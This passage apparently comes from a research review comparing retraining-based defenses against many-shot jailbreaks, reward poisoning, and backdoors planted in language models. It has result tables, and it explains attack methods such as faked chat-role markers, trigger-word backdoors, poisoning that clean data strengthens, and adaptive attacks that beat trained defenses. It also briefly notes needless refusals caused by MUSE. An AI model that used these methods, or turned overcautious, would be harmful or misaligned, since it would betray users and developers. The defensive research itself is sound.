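These results are weak evidence about retraining in general, because MTSA and MUSE prepare a model for harmful requests that build up over a conversation, not for a long run of harmful demonstrations. A fairer comparison for SafeEnd would be a model fine-tuned on many-shot attacks.

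That doesn't explain everything, because two of the four attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, build up over a conversation. The fine-tuned models should have done best against those two, but they didn't. On Llama, MTSA cut the attack success rate to between 42 and 45 percent of its undefended level in all eight tests, and MUSE cut it to between 39 and 41 percent. Such similar results are surprising for attacks that work so differently. The fine-tuning may have made the model more cautious about everything, which would also explain why MUSE led to so many needless refusals.

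SafeEnd also can't replace safety training, since it restores a tendency to refuse that the model must already have. The test therefore compared two additions to a safety-trained model. A developer could use both, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the combination. SafeEnd's advantage might also shrink against an attacker who knew the refusal.

### Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery tested a fairer baseline in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer. The rest, meant to preserve the model's normal abilities, were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that it had to solve from examples.

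Ackerman and Panickssery combined this training with input cleaning. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and an attacker can copy these markers to make invented answers look like the model's own. A company that hosts the model can delete the markers from the user's text, but the attacker can then make up new ones. The researchers therefore included made-up markers in half of the training attacks and tested input cleaning against attacks that used them.

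The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated as appropriate. The attacks contained 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions.

| Test | No defense | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
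| Insulting the user | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

After fine-tuning, at most 4 percent of the attacks succeeded. With SafeEnd, about the same share of many-shot attacks succeeded on the same model. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the figures can't show which method is better, but they suggest that MTSA and MUSE understate how well fine-tuning can defend against this attack.

Input cleaning did as well as fine-tuning on harmful questions, and it didn't require changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning was clearly better only against insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that input cleaning worked partly because a model of this size can't interpret unfamiliar markers. A larger model might be able to, in which case fine-tuning would matter more.

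Fine-tuning also stopped additional harmful examples from making a harmful answer more probable on three of the four test sets. On the first set of questions, the probability still rose, but slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again there at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They could test only a quarter of that length, but many current models accept prompts much longer than 32,000 tokens.

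Anil and colleagues found that safety training hardly changed this growth. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to the made-up markers in their training data. A model fine-tuned without these markers did not resist kinds of attack that were absent from its training set.

Fine-tuning mostly preserved the model's ordinary abilities. The model learned a new labeling task from demonstrations as well as it had before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But when judges compared replies in long, ordinary conversations, they chose the original model's reply 52 to 59 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18 to 23 percent of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied conversations in the training data would reduce this problem.

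### Training a model to cope with false examples

Learning to refuse doesn't help with film reviews that carry false labels, because the model has to keep learning from the correctly labeled demonstrations while giving less weight to the mislabeled ones.

A small regression model shows why this is difficult. Chen and colleagues cite earlier theory in which a simplified form of attention works like gradient descent on the demonstrations. Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a list of numbers x. Starting from a model that always predicts zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error of N demonstrations gives

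ŷ = (η / N) × Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where η is the size of the step and x_i · x measures how closely demonstration i matches the query. If an attacker changes one answer, y_j, by an amount d, the prediction moves by

(η / N) × d × (x_j · x)

With 40 demonstrations, η = 1 and x_j · x = 1, raising one answer by 400 moves the prediction by 10. The shift has no upper limit, because the attacker can always choose a larger d. Retraining could make η smaller, but this would reduce the influence of the sound demonstrations by the same factor. To resist the attack, a model has to treat extreme answers differently from ordinary ones, much as a median does, and this formula can't do that. Earlier theoretical work on adversarially trained linear transformers doesn't cover this attack, because it assumes clean demonstrations.

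A full transformer is more flexible and can learn to discount false answers, at least in simple tasks. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a small transformer to choose 500 times among five options with unknown average payoffs. Its context listed its earlier choices and their rewards, which served as demonstrations. An attacker could falsify about 40 percent of the rewards.

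The researchers trained the model and its attackers together on 200 tasks. In each round, the attackers learned to lower the model's true reward, and the model learned to name the best option despite the false rewards. They used both fixed attackers, which shift the reward for each option by a set amount, and reactive attackers, which adjust each false reward based on the earlier choices.

The table shows regret, the true reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

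| Adversarial training | No attack | Fixed attacker | Reactive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Against reactive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed attackers cut regret under a fixed attack by nearly two thirds but made little difference under a reactive one, where the drop from 97.9 to 88.1 is well within the margin of error. Training against reactive attackers helped under both attacks, though it seems to have made the model worse when nobody attacked. Under a fixed attack, it left regret at 38.0, two thirds higher than the 22.8 achieved by training against fixed attackers, although Sasnauskas and colleagues call this difference quite small.

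They suggest that the model learns which rewards are plausible for tasks of this kind and discounts the rest. This training requires a known family of tasks and a correct answer for every training case. In another test, replacing 30 percent of the correct answers with the second-best option raised regret under a fixed attack from 24.2 to 41.2. A developer could meet these conditions for film reviews but hardly for a general assistant, whose users bring tasks that nobody planned for. The results come from small transformers, so it is still unknown whether similar training would protect a language model against a poisoned template.

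### Removing a backdoor by further training

A fine-tuned classifier has a different weakness, because an attacker with access to its training data can plant a backdoor in the weights. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared two defenses against such a backdoor in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They planted it with 60 poisoned examples, so that a trigger word at the end of a film review made the model answer "positive". One defense put two clean demonstrations in the prompt, and the other changed the weights by continuing training on clean data. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews containing the trigger that each model labeled correctly.

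| Model | Trained on clean data only | Backdoor, no defense | Two clean demonstrations | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.5 | 10.9 | 42.1 | 98.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.1 | 0.9 | 92.1 | 95.7 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 94.5 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 97.6 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 96.1 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 98.0 |

Continued training restored normal accuracy on negative reviews in all four models, while the demonstrations did so in only one and had almost no effect on the two Flan-T5 models. The test put the demonstrations at a disadvantage, since it used fewer than the ten that Mo and colleagues used for the same task. After continued training, however, Llama 2 7B scored 86.1 percent on positive reviews with the trigger, compared with 99.2 percent for the model trained only on clean data.

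Further training on clean data doesn't always work this well. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) planted backdoors that made Llama 2 7B answer rudely. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the attack succeeded 96.3 percent of the time before further training on 128 clean examples and 94.5 percent afterwards. The amount of poison may explain the difference, because Kim and Lee poisoned 20 percent of the training data, whereas Qiang and colleagues poisoned less than 2 percent.

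Kim and Lee's own method, MB-Defense, has two stages. The developer first adds four triggers of their own to the training data, each paired with a string of random words and each covering 1 percent of the examples. This is meant to make the model handle all triggers, including the attacker's, in a similar way internally. The developer then trains the model to ignore the four known triggers, in the hope that it will ignore the unknown one too. The second stage minimizes

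CE(x, y) − λ × log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

x is an ordinary instruction and y is its proper answer. x_d is the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers, and y_d is the random words. CE is the usual training loss, which keeps the model following instructions. The second term rewards the model for favoring the proper answer over the random words when the trigger is present. π denotes probability, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

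Some evidence suggests that the first stage works as Kim and Lee intended. After this stage, the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior, and they moved the model's internal state in partly the same directions as the attacker's triggers did.

In one test with Llama 2 7B, where the trigger was a particular writing style, MB-Defense lowered attack success from 83.5 percent to zero, but the 128 clean examples alone had lowered it to 1.8 percent. The sentence-structure trigger is stronger evidence for MB-Defense, which also lowered that attack's success to zero where clean examples had failed. Over 16 tests of MB-Defense on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, no attack succeeded more than 3.7 percent of the time.

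The defense reduced accuracy on ordinary instructions to between 77 and 89 percent on Qwen3 8B, compared with 90 percent for a model trained only on clean data. It can also fail badly if the developer adds too many triggers. On Qwen3 1.7B, attacks succeeded at most 0.5 percent of the time with four added triggers, but between 38.5 and 97.2 percent of the time with six. Kim and Lee think six triggers taught the model to react to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success rate directly, so they would have to plant test backdoors to find a safe number of triggers.

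The first stage takes place during fine-tuning, so MB-Defense suits whoever runs that training better than someone who downloads the finished model.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data to suspect training data as a precaution can cause a backdoor to form. In the number-list test by Clarke and colleagues, the model did not learn to answer the trigger name in German until they added clean lists.

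The effect doesn't depend on number lists. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples paired the trigger name with outdated names for birds. When trained on these alone, Qwen3 8B gave 19th-century-style answers to about 8 percent of general questions that included the trigger name. Adding 20,000 clean examples that used current bird names raised the share to 72 percent.

These results weaken the case for offline inspection. The poisoned number lists contained no German, so a reader would have found nothing wrong. Training a test model on the suspect data alone would also have revealed nothing, because the behavior appeared only after the researchers added clean data. A developer therefore has to test the model trained on the full mixture, and even then might not think to try the trigger.

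The kind of clean data matters. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In a test with examples of cheating on graded tasks, however, general instructions raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger prompt from 6.7 to 9.7 percent. The share was 15.7 percent with clean data that closely matched the poison.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean and poisoned data in one round of training, whereas Qiang and colleagues added clean data after the model had learned the backdoor. So none of this shows that continued training backfires.

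### Voting among separately trained models

Only one of the retraining methods here comes with a proof of how much tampering it can withstand. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts, fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each, and chose which software tool an agent should use by a vote among the copies. In the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 training examples, or 0.5 percent of the total, to change which tool was chosen.

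Voting over separate subsets of demonstrations relies on the same argument, but it can withstand a larger share of altered data because in-context learning can work with so few examples per voter. If each voter sees g examples, a unanimous vote can withstand changes to at most about 1/(2g) of all the examples. This limit is 0.5 percent for training subsets of 100 examples and 12.5 percent for prompts of four.

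A larger share isn't necessarily safer in practice. An attacker may find it easier to slip 250 examples into a large public dataset than to alter five of the 40 demonstrations a developer chose by hand.

The 500 models chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the examples lowers accuracy. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but answering a query on the same hardware took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

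The guarantee is much weaker for free text. With 20 models trained on data about preferred answers, a basic vote could be guaranteed to protect only about the first six tokens of a reply from a single altered training example. The proof also covers only changes to the training data, so a manipulated prompt could still mislead all the models at once.

### Adaptive attacks on retrained models

Retraining alone doesn't stop an attacker who adapts to it. Three of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign, which trains agents to ignore instructions hidden in the text they read, let through 2 percent of static attacks on AgentDojo, but an adaptive search raised the attack success rate to 96 percent. Adaptive attacks also succeeded in every tested case against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and StruQ, another defense against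 hidden instructions.

Prompt-based defenses did just as badly in the same study, so these tests give no reason to prefer retraining. The tests also don't show that the two approaches are equally weak, because the study wasn't designed to rank defenses.

Nasr and colleagues blame training on fixed sets of attacks. They point to image classifiers, where real robustness has come only from training that creates new attacks against the current model at every step, and has covered only the kinds of attack used in training. The results of Sasnauskas and colleagues fit this well. Their model resisted reactive attackers only after it was trained against them, and the attackers kept learning throughout that training.

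### Costs and protection side by side

The table lists the main methods. The rows come from different tests, so the protection figures show how much each method changed its own results but can't be used to rank the methods. For the two defenses tested on film reviews with a trigger, the accuracy loss is measured on positive reviews, relative to a model trained only on clean data.

| Method | Protection | Guarantee | Accuracy loss | Data needed | Training cost | Extra cost per query |
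|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEnd | Attack success from 76.7 to 2.8% | None | 0.3 points | One refusal | None | About 0.05 seconds |
| MUSE | Attack success from 76.7 to 30.3% | None | 1.8 points, and more needless refusals | Safety conversations | 4.2 hours | None |
| Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks | Appropriate replies from 4–79% to 96–100% | None | No clear loss on benchmarks, but less popular replies in long chats | About 4,000 examples | One pass through the data | None |
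| Adversarial training against reactive attackers | Regret under attack from 97.9 to 37.1 | None | Regret without attack from 12.1 to 21.3 | Many tasks with known best answers | 400 rounds | None |
| Two clean demonstrations | Triggered negative reviews correct: from 1–11% to 6–92% | None | Up to 16 points | Two examples | None | Two more demonstrations |
| Continued training | Triggered negative reviews correct: from 1–11% to 96–98% | None | 3 to 13 points | Clean training data | Another round of fine-tuning | None |
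| MB-Defense | Attack success at most 3.7% in 16 tests | None | 2 to 14 points | 128 clean examples and four added triggers | Fine-tuning in two stages | None |
| Vote among 500 fine-tuned models | At least 249 of 50,000 examples to change the median answer | Yes, for training data | Unclear | 50,000 examples | Under two hours | About 150 seconds on one processor |
| Vote over ten prompts of four demonstrations | Up to four of 40 altered demonstrations, if the vote is unanimous | Yes, for demonstrations | Depends on the task | 40 demonstrations | None | Ten runs instead of one |
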